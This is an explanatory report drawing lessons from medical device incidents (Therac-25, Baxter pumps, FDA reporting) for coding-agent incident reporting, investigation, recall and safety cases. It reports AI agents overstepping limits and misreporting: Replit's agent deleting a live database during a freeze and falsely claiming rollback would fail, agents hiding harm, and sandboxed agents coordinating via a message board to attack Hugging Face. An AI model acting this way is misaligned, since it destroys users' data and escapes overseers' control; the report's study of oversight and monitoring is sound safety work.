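Reports of harm from coding agents also need to be compared across users. A developer whose agent deletes all the data in a database table may blame a badly worded request. If 40 developers report the same loss after the same update, the wording is a much less likely cause.

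### Missing, late and unclear reports

The FDA receives over two million medical device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. It publishes them in a database called MAUDE, which it planned to move into a new system in May 2026.

FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns readers not to use the reports to calculate how often a device causes harm or to compare devices. One reason is that the database doesn't show how much people use each device. Suppose pump A has 100 reports and pump B has 20, but hospitals own 10,000 of pump A and 500 of pump B. That is one report for every 100 of pump A and one for every 25 of pump B, so pump B could be more dangerous despite having fewer reports. Many events also go unreported, and a report doesn't establish that the device caused the harm.

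Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The FDA's files contain about 53,000 device records for 2000 and 2.9 million for 2025, a 54-fold increase. This doesn't mean devices became 54 times as dangerous, because hospitals now use more of them and the reporting rules have changed. Until 2019, for example, an FDA programme let some makers report certain events in summaries that didn't appear in MAUDE. Ending the programme could raise the public count without any extra harm to patients.

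Late reports cause a different problem. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) studied 4.4 million reports from manufacturers that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022.

| When the FDA received the report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days, as the rules require | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
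| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the dates were missing or invalid | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release about the study, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, counts more than 1.2 million reports as late. That total includes the 685,000 reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports, including reports of 1,004 deaths, were late by the manufacturers' own dates.

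Three makers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, and infusion pumps were among the devices with many late reports. Delays concentrated in a few devices hinder detection more than the same number spread evenly over thousands of products, because they can hide most of the evidence about one device. The study couldn't determine why makers reported late or whether the delays harmed patients.

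Reports can also arrive on time but lack essential facts, even when the form has a field for them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines 943 reports about devices that use AI and calls the extent of missing data a significant concern.

### Public records of agent incidents

For coding agents, researchers have to piece together much of the record from news stories, company posts and bug reports. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) assembled 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. They required each record to have a source they could open and an exact quotation supporting it.

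Only 184 of the registry's 487 records involve real harm. Most of the others describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported to a vendor. Ninety-two records involve no attacker, and in 87 of those the agent or other AI system had already done real harm. The registry therefore contains very few accidents that someone stopped in time. People seldom publish these near misses, but they must happen far more often than the other five records suggest, since Anthropic alone has described several among its own staff.

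The ROGUE-AI catalogue is smaller, with 199 incidents, because its entry rules are stricter. Each incident had to result from an action the agent chose. Wang and colleagues began with 253 reported incidents and compared each with the most detailed source available. They corrected details in 76 of the reports, usually a number, a date or a model name. Two reports conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

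Many incidents probably appear in both collections, as the Replit deletion does, so adding the totals would count them twice. The collections also differ in scope. The registry includes 44 records about physical machines that don't use generative AI, and almost all of those records involve real harm.

The AI Incident Database covers a much wider range of AI failures and groups public reports about the same event. Its labels for a system's autonomy are optional, and its core format doesn't require details such as which tools an agent could use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about hazards as well as actual harm.

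The OECD monitor's entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, shows the limits of automated records. Its AI-written summary correctly classifies the event as real harm to property. But the entry lists real estate as an affected industry, although PocketOS's customers rent out cars. It also omits the overly powerful access token and Railway's recovery of the data. Someone who read only this entry would learn that an agent had deleted a database, but not how to prevent it from happening again.

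### Why rising counts aren't rates

In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about a sevenfold increase in the monthly rate. Incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59 over the same periods.

This doesn't show that an agent has become more likely to cause an accident on any given task. Suppose agents carried out 100 million tasks in 2025. If they carried out 1 billion in the first ten months of 2026, the reported accident rate fell by about 40%, but if they carried out only 200 million, it nearly tripled. The catalogue doesn't include the number of tasks, so we can't tell from it whether the rate rose or fell.

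Publicity also affects the count, because after a few famous deletions journalists look for more and developers are more likely to describe their own. The rise from 13 to 77 documented accidents is reasonable evidence that agent accidents are a bigger problem in total, however many tasks agents carried out, but it is weak evidence about the risk of a single task.

Comparisons within a catalogue can mislead for similar reasons. Among the registry's records of generative AI agents taking action, real harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But most of the assistant records came from researchers who had found a weakness before anyone was hurt, while many of the autonomous ones came from accidents and attacks. The gap therefore doesn't show that autonomy makes agents several times as dangerous.

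Kumar and colleagues also adjusted the figures for the whole registry to give each level of autonomy the same mix of sources. The steep rise then disappeared, and the shares with real harm, from least to most autonomous, were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. Some groups are too small for precise adjusted figures, so these figures don't prove that autonomy is harmless either.

A few large sources can also shift the percentages. Real harm occurred in 24% of the registry's records of generative AI agents taking action. Excluding one security researcher's website raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, say none of their counts should be used to rank vendors or estimate risk.

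In 1986, GAO suggested a better way to track device problems, which was to have a representative sample of hospitals report them. Agent vendors or an independent body could do the same with companies. Suppose 200 randomly chosen companies agree to report every harmful action for three months, along with the number of tasks their agents carried out. If they report 12 harmful actions in 60,000 tasks, the rate is 1 in 5,000, and the true rate is probably between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 3,000. Those 12 reports would be better evidence of risk than hundreds of news stories, although they would still omit any harm the companies didn't notice.

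### Reporting duties in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act has two sets of reporting duties for serious incidents. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights

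Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They normally have 15 days to report a serious incident to national authorities, 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if it disrupts critical infrastructure. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Running migrations for an online shop isn't on the list of sensitive uses.

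Article 55 covers the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since 2 August 2025, these developers have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law limits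 that term to dangers such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

The deletion of a company's database would rarely have to be reported under any of these rules. SB 53's thresholds are far too high, and Article 73 won't normally cover the agent. Under Article 55, someone could argue that a loss that destroyed a company was serious harm to property, but losing a table that the shop restored within an hour would almost certainly not count.

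The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an older law, is more likely to apply. It counts the accidental loss or destruction of personal data as a data breach. A company that loses customers' records must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the loss, unless it is unlikely to put those people at risk. If the shop has customers in the EU, it should check this duty first. But the law was written to protect people's data, and the authority may never learn which agent deleted the records or which safeguard failed.

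The AI laws also place most of their duties on developers, just as US device law placed most of its duties on manufacturers before 1990. When an agent deletes the wrong table on a customer's server, the model's developer often can't see the error, and the customer, who can, usually has no duty to report it to the developer.

### What a useful report contains

An incident report should include whether a safeguard held and which tools the agent could access, because other teams need these facts to find out whether they are exposed to the same danger. In 390 of the Agent Incident Registry's 487 records, the public sources don't show whether a safeguard held. All 487 records lack information about the tools the agent could access.

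Suppose the shop's agent does remove the leading zeros from customers' phone numbers. A minimum report might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Dates | Changed 3 March, discovered 5 March, reported 6 March |
| Agent | Exact versions of the model, agent program, prompt and settings |
| Task | "Put all customer phone numbers in the same format" |
| Harmful action | A script that stored phone numbers as whole numbers |
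| Access | The live customer table, through the migration service only |
| Safeguards | A developer approved the script; the row limit didn't trigger; a data check raised the alarm |
| Harm | 3,100 wrong phone numbers and 14 missed deliveries; all numbers restored from a backup |
| Cause | Confirmed by running the script on a copy |
| Exposure | 240 live migrations with this version since January |
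| Response | The service now rejects changes that turn phone numbers into whole numbers |

The dates have to be separate because they reveal different delays. In the example, nobody noticed the damage for two days, and the shop took another day to report it. Everhart and colleagues could measure late reporting only because makers had to record when they learned of each event.

The cause field should allow "suspected" and "unknown". Otherwise, people may guess just to complete the form, or wait weeks until they are certain. The shop can send a short report on the first day and add to it later under the same number, as device makers do with follow-up reports to the FDA.

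The exposure field supplies the denominator that MAUDE lacks. One incident in 240 migrations doesn't give a precise rate, but the same kind of figure from 50 companies could start to give one. Companies also have to include months without incidents, because figures from only the companies that had an accident would make the rate look too high.

People should also be able to file a report before anything goes wrong, like the record that Salomon and colleagues recommend for a dangerous setup. The report should include how long the setup has existed and which agents and credentials it affects. If an accident does happen, the team links it to that report, so that the case stays open until the setup is fixed, even if the data has already been restored.

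People will report more readily if reporting doesn't count against them. Under US device rules, a report isn't necessarily an admission that the device or its maker caused the harm, and the reporter may explicitly deny it. The FDA also removes trade secrets and personal information before it publishes reports. A private registry can likewise remove names, customer data and credentials, but it can't protect a company in court. Some companies therefore won't report unless the law gives their reports similar protection.

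The shop should send its report to the agent's vendor and to any other company whose product failed to stop the harm. After the PocketOS deletion, the vendor could have changed how the agent reacts to a failed credential, but only Railway could extend its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs.

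## Investigating an incident and withdrawing the agent

After an incident report, someone has to find the cause and decide whether people should keep using the agent during the investigation. AECL did both badly with the Therac-25. By September 1985 it had fixed a suspected cause without confirming it. Hospitals kept treating patients with the machine until February 1987, and four more patients received overdoses in that time.

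### What AECL told the hospitals

After the Marietta overdose in June 1985, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it couldn't. The company didn't investigate, even after the patient sued in November.

AECL blamed the July overdose in Hamilton on a small switch that reported the turntable's position. To study it, engineers wired the suspected error into the equipment. This exposed weaknesses in the design, but it couldn't show that the switch had failed in Hamilton, and the company's tests of the switch were "inconclusive". In August, AECL wrote to its four US users and told them to check the turntable by eye, but didn't mention that a patient had been hurt. After changing the switches, AECL told users they could resume normal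 operation.

| Date and hospital | AECL's answer | Overdoses by then |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta | The machine couldn't fire without spreading the beam | 1 |
| February 1986, Yakima | No malfunction or operator error could have caused the damage, and there were apparently no similar cases | 3 |
| March 1986, Tyler | An overdose wasn't possible, and AECL knew of no others | 4 |

Fritz Hager, the Tyler physicist, reported that AECL said it knew of no other cases. Whether or not AECL knew about Marietta by then, it had known about Hamilton since July 1985. Such answers did harm because the hospitals couldn't examine the software themselves, and each thought its case was the only one.

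In Tyler, AECL's engineers suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found none. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April 1986, before it had found the cause. Four days later, the machine overdosed a second patient.

This time Hager took the machine out of service immediately and reproduced the fault with the operator. AECL phoned the next day to say it couldn't reproduce the fault, and succeeded only after he explained how fast to type. Hager first measured the dose at 804 rads, but the beam had overwhelmed his instrument, and AECL later measured 25,000 rads. Anyone who reproduces a failure has to check that the measuring instrument still works under the conditions of the failure.

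### The notice that the FDA rejected

On 15 April 1986, AECL told users to disable the key that moved the cursor up. The FDA rejected this notice on 2 May because it described neither the defect nor the hazard and gave no reason for disabling the key. The agency also objected that the letter didn't sound urgent and implied that the inconvenience to operators mattered more than disabling the key. The letter didn't tell operators that a quick correction could kill a patient, so they had little reason to leave the key disabled when they were busy.

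The FDA declared the machine defective the same day and demanded a corrective action plan. AECL's first version was followed by five revisions.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | 13 June 1986 | Six items, including a repair of the Tyler fault |
| Revision 1 | 12 November 1986 | Twelve more software changes and a test plan |
| Revision 2 | 22 December 1986 | Dose faults suspend the treatment, with clear error messages |
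| Revision 3 | 5 March 1987 | A repair of the Yakima fault and a turntable interlock |
| Revision 4 | 1 May 1987 | Changes requested by the FDA and users |
| Revision 5 | 21 July 1987 | Results of the tests and safety analysis |

Much of the delay came from missing evidence. When the FDA asked for a documented test plan, AECL replied that it had no single plan because it had tested the hardware and software over many years.

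Hospitals kept using the machine under temporary instructions while this went on, and in January 1987 it overdosed a second patient in Yakima. On 10 February, nine months after declaring the machine defective, the FDA asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using it routinely, and Canada's regulator did the same. Hospitals could still use it for patients whose need outweighed the risk. The halt lasted until August, when AECL expected to finish the changes, including the new hardware interlocks.

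Withdrawing the Therac-25 in May 1986 would have prevented the last overdose, but would also have interrupted treatment for cancer patients. Leveson and Turner say there is no simple rule for withdrawing a device that also saves lives. The case for withdrawing the Therac-25 was still strong, because AECL, the manufacturer, had already been wrong about the cause once.

The FDA's checks also found problems late in the process. AECL had sent a set of test results to show that the Tyler repair worked, but they appeared to show that it didn't. AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and it repeated the test. The safety analysis that the FDA required then identified four hazardous parts of the system that revision 4 didn't cover.

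### What the users' meetings added

Therac-25 users formed a group and first met in August 1986. Several had added safety hardware to their own machines. AECL said that one such addition, an interlock at a Vancouver clinic, was redundant, but the users disagreed. They also complained that they were getting incomplete information. AECL's representative answered that the company didn't want to spread rumours.

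At the second meeting, in March 1987, the users, AECL, and the US and Canadian regulators went through all six accidents and ranked the changes they wanted. A Canadian regulator said they reached agreement in one day, after months of letters between AECL and the FDA. By the third meeting, in July, AECL had added three of the hardware changes users had requested.

The users asked AECL for the source code to help them investigate, and AECL refused. They also asked for a printed record of what the machine had done, and AECL said the machine didn't have enough memory. Leveson and Turner explain that without such a record, nobody can tell whether a sensor gave wrong information, the software gave a wrong command, or the equipment carried out a correct command wrongly.

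Companies that use the same coding agent could hold similar meetings. If three companies had each seen a single strange deletion, they might notice by comparing logs that all three deletions followed the same update.

### When repairs keep failing

The Therac-25 returned to use after one long correction, but Baxter never fully corrected its Colleague infusion pump. The FDA began working with Baxter on the pump's faults in 1999 and seized some pumps in 2005. In 2006 they agreed to a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. Baxter stopped selling the pump in the US and had to correct those already in hospitals. FDA's *Questions and Answers About the Baxter Colleague Recall, Refund, and Replacement Action* reports seven Class I recalls from 2005 to 2009.

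One of those recalls involved pumps that Baxter had just upgraded. FDA warned that if someone programmed a three-channel pump while all three channels were running, a software fault could stop all three infusions. The Silver Sheet's *Class I recall for Colleague pumps* reports that Baxter recalled 4,500 upgraded pumps in June 2007 after 16 serious injuries. According to Medical Device Daily, the replacements included three-channel pumps without the upgrade, so some hospitals presumably went back to using pumps with the old defects.

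Two months later, the FDA (2007) warned that Baxter might have returned some pumps without servicing them. Baxter had found falsified repair and test records at its centre in Phoenix, Arizona, and the recall at first covered 534 pumps of two models. A record marked "corrected" is weak evidence that a device was fixed unless someone checks the device.

FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Colleague, Colleague CX and CXE Volumetric Infusion Pumps* (2009) covers 221,097 pumps worldwide with failures that could interrupt treatment. Baxter sent hospitals instructions and told them to have spare pumps ready, but the recalled pumps stayed in use. Claims Journal (2009) reported that the Colleague had by then been linked to at least 19 deaths, though a link doesn't show that the pump caused each death.

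In April 2010, Baxter proposed to start its next round of corrections to the Colleague pump in May 2012 and finish in 2013. Its chief executive told shareholders that the improvements the FDA wanted were "close to impossible" without redesigning the pump, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA orders Baxter International to recall and destroy faulty hospital pumps* (2010). The FDA rejected the schedule and ordered Baxter to recall and destroy every Colleague pump in the US, as many as 200,000 by the agency's estimate.

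### What the withdrawal cost hospitals

Hospitals couldn't just stop using the pumps, because delivering drugs by hand or by gravity has its own risks and the FDA worried about a shortage of replacements. The final order from FDA (2010) therefore gave hospitals two years to switch. To keep getting parts and service, a hospital had to file a "certificate of medical necessity", signed by a senior manager, that gave the date by which it expected to stop using the pumps. Baxter (2010) asked for the form, with a list of serial numbers, by 14 November.

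The refund could be as low as $1,500 for a single-channel pump, while Baxter's replacement, the Sigma Spectrum, had a list price of $4,300. Hospitals that had bought directly from Baxter could choose a free replacement instead. Baxter expected to spend $400 million to $600 million, or about $2,000 to $3,000 per pump.

Changing equipment also caused new errors. Ruck (2011) describes hospitals that went back to an older Baxter pump, the Flo-Gard, and then reported a series of mistakes by nurses who weren't used to it. The Sigma Spectrum was also recalled, in September 2010, because it could deliver fluid at the wrong rate. In its order, the FDA had told Baxter to remind hospitals to validate any replacement before using it.

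The online shop would face a small version of this problem if it withdrew its migration agent. Its developers are supposed to write migrations by hand until a safe version of the agent is ready, but they'll be slow and make mistakes if they haven't written one for a year. Writing one a month would keep them in practice. The shop can also decide in advance when to stop repairing the agent, for example after two corrections have failed to remove the same hazard.

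### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing Replit's coding agent. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system, but the agent deleted the live database. Fortune reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission, broken explicit instructions and panicked when queries came back empty. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him, wrongly, that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin recovered the data himself, but he might have given up on it if he had believed the agent. He later said that he should have challenged what it told him.

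Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had been working in development when it deleted production data, which "should never be possible". The company started separating development and production databases automatically and improved its rollback system. It also began work on a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making them.

Separating the databases is the most important of these fixes because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying a freeze. Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the incident supports this, since the live records were intact in all 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. The result doesn't prove that Lemkin's agent deleted the data in the same way, because the researchers didn't have Replit's logs.

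### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Replit can fix a problem such as tests using the live database, but it can't act on the agent's explanation that it "panicked". A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other reply, by producing likely text from the conversation so far. It usually has no separate record of why it chose an earlier command. A leading question such as "Why did you ignore my instructions?" also influences the answer.

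An agent's confession can still be a useful lead, because it may name a command or file that investigators can look up. In Lemkin's case, the agent correctly admitted breaking the freeze but was wrong about the rollback, and nothing in its replies showed which claim was true. Agents also often fail to mention the harm at all, as the Gemini 3.5 Flash agents did in more than half of their harmful test sessions.

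Experiments are better evidence of cause. When Wang and colleagues replayed the first harmful step of 208 sessions, they also changed one thing at a time. They counted something as a cause only if changing it at least halved the harm and adding a neutral note of the same length didn't. They found at least one cause in 118 sessions. The most common causes were that the task asked for the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent never saw the hazard (53 sessions).

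In 62 of the 118 sessions, two or more changes each halved the harm, so an investigation that stops at the first plausible cause will often miss another.

### What to preserve

The two Yakima accidents show how much an investigation depends on what people keep. After the first, the hospital couldn't recreate the setup because it had thrown away the trays that might have explained the stripes on the patient's skin. In the second, the operator had forgotten to remove a sheet of film from under the patient. The hospital's physicist exposed new film with the turntable in the mirror position, and it appeared to match the original sheet, which was good evidence that the turntable had been in that position during the accident.

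For an agent, the equivalent evidence is mostly in logs and settings.

| Evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Every command, with its time and output | What the agent did, whatever it says it did |
| The account or token behind each request | Which permission allowed the harm |
| Exact versions of the model and agent program, with the prompt and settings | Whether the test uses the same agent |
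| The full conversation and the files the agent read | What the agent could have known |
| A copy of the damaged database, its settings and any state files | What condition the system was in |
| Approvals and blocked attempts | Which safeguards worked |

The log should identify each token without storing the secret itself. The shop should restore its backup to a new database, because restoring over the damaged one destroys evidence. On the first day, it should also ask the vendor to keep its logs of the session.

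Public reports usually omit most of this information. Of the 51 replications in which the five main models caused no harm, 11 needed a product detail that the report had left out.

### A procedure for the shop

Suppose the shop's hourly check shows that 900 orders are missing from the live database, and no approved script deleted them. The agent says it misread its task.

1. Contain the harm. The shop removes the agent's credentials, closes its open database connections and stops its scheduled jobs. Changing a password isn't enough, because it usually leaves existing connections open. Nobody asks the agent to repair the damage.
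2. Preserve the evidence. The shop copies the logs and the database before it restores anything. The log shows that the deletion came from an old reporting account, whose login was in a settings file for the test system.
3. Reproduce the failure with and without the suspected cause. The shop builds a disposable copy of the live system and runs the same task ten times with the old settings file and ten times with a corrected one. If the agent deletes orders in six runs with the old file and none with the new one, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the file made no difference, all six would fall in the first group about once in 185 tries. Two deletions in three runs against none in three would happen by chance one time in five.
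4. Search for the same fault elsewhere. The shop looks for the reporting account and similar settings files in every project, including those that use a different agent. The Therac-20 had the Tyler bug too, and nobody had looked for it there until patients had died.
5. Notify the people who could have the same problem.
6. Correct every cause the tests found. The shop deletes the reporting account, fixes the file and has the test system refuse to start if it's connected to live data. It then repeats the runs that failed.
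7. Decide on a return to use. Someone who doesn't need the agent back should make this decision.

The notice in step 5 has to avoid the faults of AECL's letter. It might read:

> Stop using the agent on live projects today. Some test settings contain a login that can delete live orders. One shop lost 900 orders this way. Remove the "reporting" account before you restart the agent. We haven't yet confirmed whether other accounts are affected.

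Each incident should also become a permanent test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that pre-deployment tests missed, and OpenAI built new tests from those failures.

Sometimes nobody finds the cause of an incident, as with three of the six Therac-25 overdoses. The agent should then return to use only with a safeguard that would prevent the same harm whatever the cause. A week without another failure isn't enough to justify bringing it back. The Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas, went back into use after 17 days because nobody could find anything wrong with it.

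### Stopping many agents at once

A team can stop a single agent by cutting off its credentials, but a company that runs thousands needs a central way to stop them. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents in environments that were supposed to be isolated. Wang and colleagues describe how agents with an impossible task opened a shared message board. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services.

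The researchers recreated the first step with 70 agents using a smaller model. Half of them lacked a key they needed. When one line in a settings file listed the board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests, the first of them 62 seconds after the run began. When the line listed a read-only page instead, none of the 70 posted. In a later version with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. That version also had an extra sentence about scoring, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result is still a good reason to test the correction as well as the cause, even when the correction looks obvious.

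OpenAI responded to the July incident by pausing some training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the pause covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many workloads also stayed paused until OpenAI had migrated and upgraded the environments they ran in.

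OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it generates text and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which check the model's actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or destructive behaviour. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the affected activity. A fast halt is of little use without fast detection. If an alert took 30 minutes and the halt followed immediately, a thousand agents that each ran a command every ten seconds would run about 180,000 commands before stopping.

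A central halt works well against harm that builds up over hours, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted a weekend. It would not have helped PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds. Stopping a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop a command the agent has already started, such as a long deletion, so the halt has to close connections and end running programs too.

### Who can recall a model

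OpenAI can halt its own training jobs, but a model sold to customers may be running in thousands of other companies, and no single party can stop every use of it.

| Who | What they can stop | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Its own agents and credentials | Other customers' agents |
| The maker of the agent program | Access through its own service, or a feature in the next update | Copies that customers have pinned to an old version |
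| The model's developer | Every use of the model on its own servers | Copies that people have downloaded |
| The host of the affected system | Tokens and dangerous operations on its platform | The same agent on other platforms |

A developer that runs the model on its own servers has more power than Baxter did, because it can switch the model off everywhere within minutes. The developer of a downloadable model can only warn people and publish a replacement. The shop pins its versions to avoid surprise changes, so it has to subscribe to safety notices, or it may keep running a version that the developer has withdrawn.

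Regulators may also have a role. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The FDA's experience suggests that settling such powers early helps. The order against Baxter relied on the consent decree that Baxter had signed four years earlier. It wasn't a recall under the FDA's general recall power, as *It's Not A Section 518 Mandatory Recall* (Shapiro, 2010) points out. Customers can similarly settle in the contract when the vendor must warn them, how long an old version stays available and who may order a stop.

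Switching off a model for everyone can do harm too. Some customers will have agents halfway through a repair, and some may have no other way to do the work. A developer could start by blocking the dangerous use, such as write access to live systems, and leave reading and planning available. If a fault destroys data, the developer should block write access at once. Customers who can't manage without write access could apply for a temporary exception, like the hospitals' certificates. They would name the system, the barrier that protects it and the date when they'll stop. The developer should grant few exceptions, because each one prolongs the danger.

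### Work that the halt interrupts

Stopping the agent can leave a database half changed or a new version of a website on only some servers. The shop's migration service, not the agent, should therefore keep track of each job. If the agent stops, the service either finishes the approved step or has the database undo it. Changes split into reversible steps, like replacing the "name" column, are the safest to interrupt.

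The service also cancels approvals for scripts that haven't run yet. The database's owner approved those scripts before anyone knew about the fault, and they may contain the same mistake. If another agent takes over, it should start from the actual state of the database, because the halted agent's notes may describe a step as finished when it isn't.

Some jobs have to be finished before the investigation ends. The FDA advised hospitals to plan for a Colleague pump failing during a high-risk infusion, for example by having one person stay with the patient while another fetched a working pump. Similarly, if a migration has locked the orders table, the shop can have one developer watch the live system and reverse the change if customers can't buy anything, while another finishes the script by hand.

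## Making the safety argument and having it checked

Whoever decides whether an agent may have live access, or get it back after an incident, needs a good reason to approve it. The online shop now has a hazard list, test results, a change plan and incident reports, but these don't show on their own whether the agent is safe enough for a particular job. To show that, engineers in several industries write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

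*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the use of safety cases to disasters such as the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, England, and the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Nuclear, rail, defence and aviation companies now write safety cases, and so do some medical device makers.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

FDA lists three elements of a safety case. For an infusion pump with a hard limit on doses, they might look like this:

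- The *claim* is a statement about the system: "The pump never starts a dose above the hard limit."
- The *evidence* is information such as test results: "The pump refused all 5,000 excessive doses that testers entered."
- The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim: "The tests covered every way of entering a dose, on the same software that hospitals receive."

Developers sometimes present evidence for a safety claim without arguing why it supports the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a published AI example that placed evidence directly beneath the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence was enough.

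Hawkins separates two kinds of doubt. A *rebuttal* is a reason to think the claim is false, such as ICU Medical's discovery that one way of programming its Plum Duo pump could bypass the maximum-dose alert. An *undercutting* doubt is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim. If the testers never corrected a patient's weight after entering a dose, the 5,000 tests would provide no evidence about such corrections, though the claim could still be true.

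### What the FDA asked pump makers for

In December 2014, the FDA recommended that infusion pump makers include a safety case in each premarket notification. It had published a draft of the recommendation in 2010, after reviewing years of pump reports.

The maker must argue that it has dealt with the causes of four broad hazards: errors in delivering the drug, the wrong drug, contamination, and injuries such as burns or electric shocks. The FDA listed many possible causes. Some involve how people react to the software, such as warnings so frequent that users ignore them, or dose limits so unsuitable that staff feel compelled to bypass them.

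The FDA recommended tracing every hazardous situation to at least one control, and every control to a check on the finished design. A separate argument should show that the list of hazards is complete. The maker should write the safety case while designing the pump, when the design can still be changed to fix any problems found, and update the case for as long as the pump is in use. FDA reviewers compare the arguments with reports of harm from pumps already on sale.

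A maker can satisfy the law without following these recommendations. The safety case also supports an application with a different legal test, which is whether the new pump is as safe and effective as one already on the market.

It is hard to tell whether pumps became safer as a result. Recalls have continued, including the five Class I corrections to the Ivenix pump's software in a little over two years, but the number of recalls doesn't show how many there would have been without safety cases. The 2014 guidance also covered testing, alarms, labelling and factory inspections, so even a clear fall in recalls wouldn't show which change had helped. A fair test would compare similar pumps with and without a safety case, and adjust for how many of each were in use.

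Evidence from other industries is also weak. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the method's value "poor". The main study they found relied on earlier literature and interviews, and reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Their verdict is more convincing because all three work on safety cases. They also note that few other safety methods have better evidence.

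### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it. Leveson has made this criticism for years, and Habli and colleagues consider it credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a case free of this bias.

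The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review called its safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" because it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Hawkins quotes the review as saying that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss.

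The quoted criticism is of this safety case's quality, not of the method, so it fits Hawkins's reading better. It doesn't fully answer the critics, though, because people accepted the Nimrod's safety case at the time, and so a bad safety case can evidently look much like a good one.

Hawkins's remedy is to have the people writing a safety argument look for flaws in it at every step, before they add more detail. In his example, they list an insulin pump's hazards as low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, then write down reasons why their argument might be wrong.

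| Doubt | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as built | A separate argument about who wrote the document and how others checked it |
| Users may modify the pump | A rebuttal, based on factory tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof |
| People may not follow the user's guide | Training records and audits once the pump is in use |
| The hazard list may be incomplete | A review of how the maker compiled it, and a way for users to report new hazards |
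| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions | A new entry in the hazard list, with its own claim and evidence |

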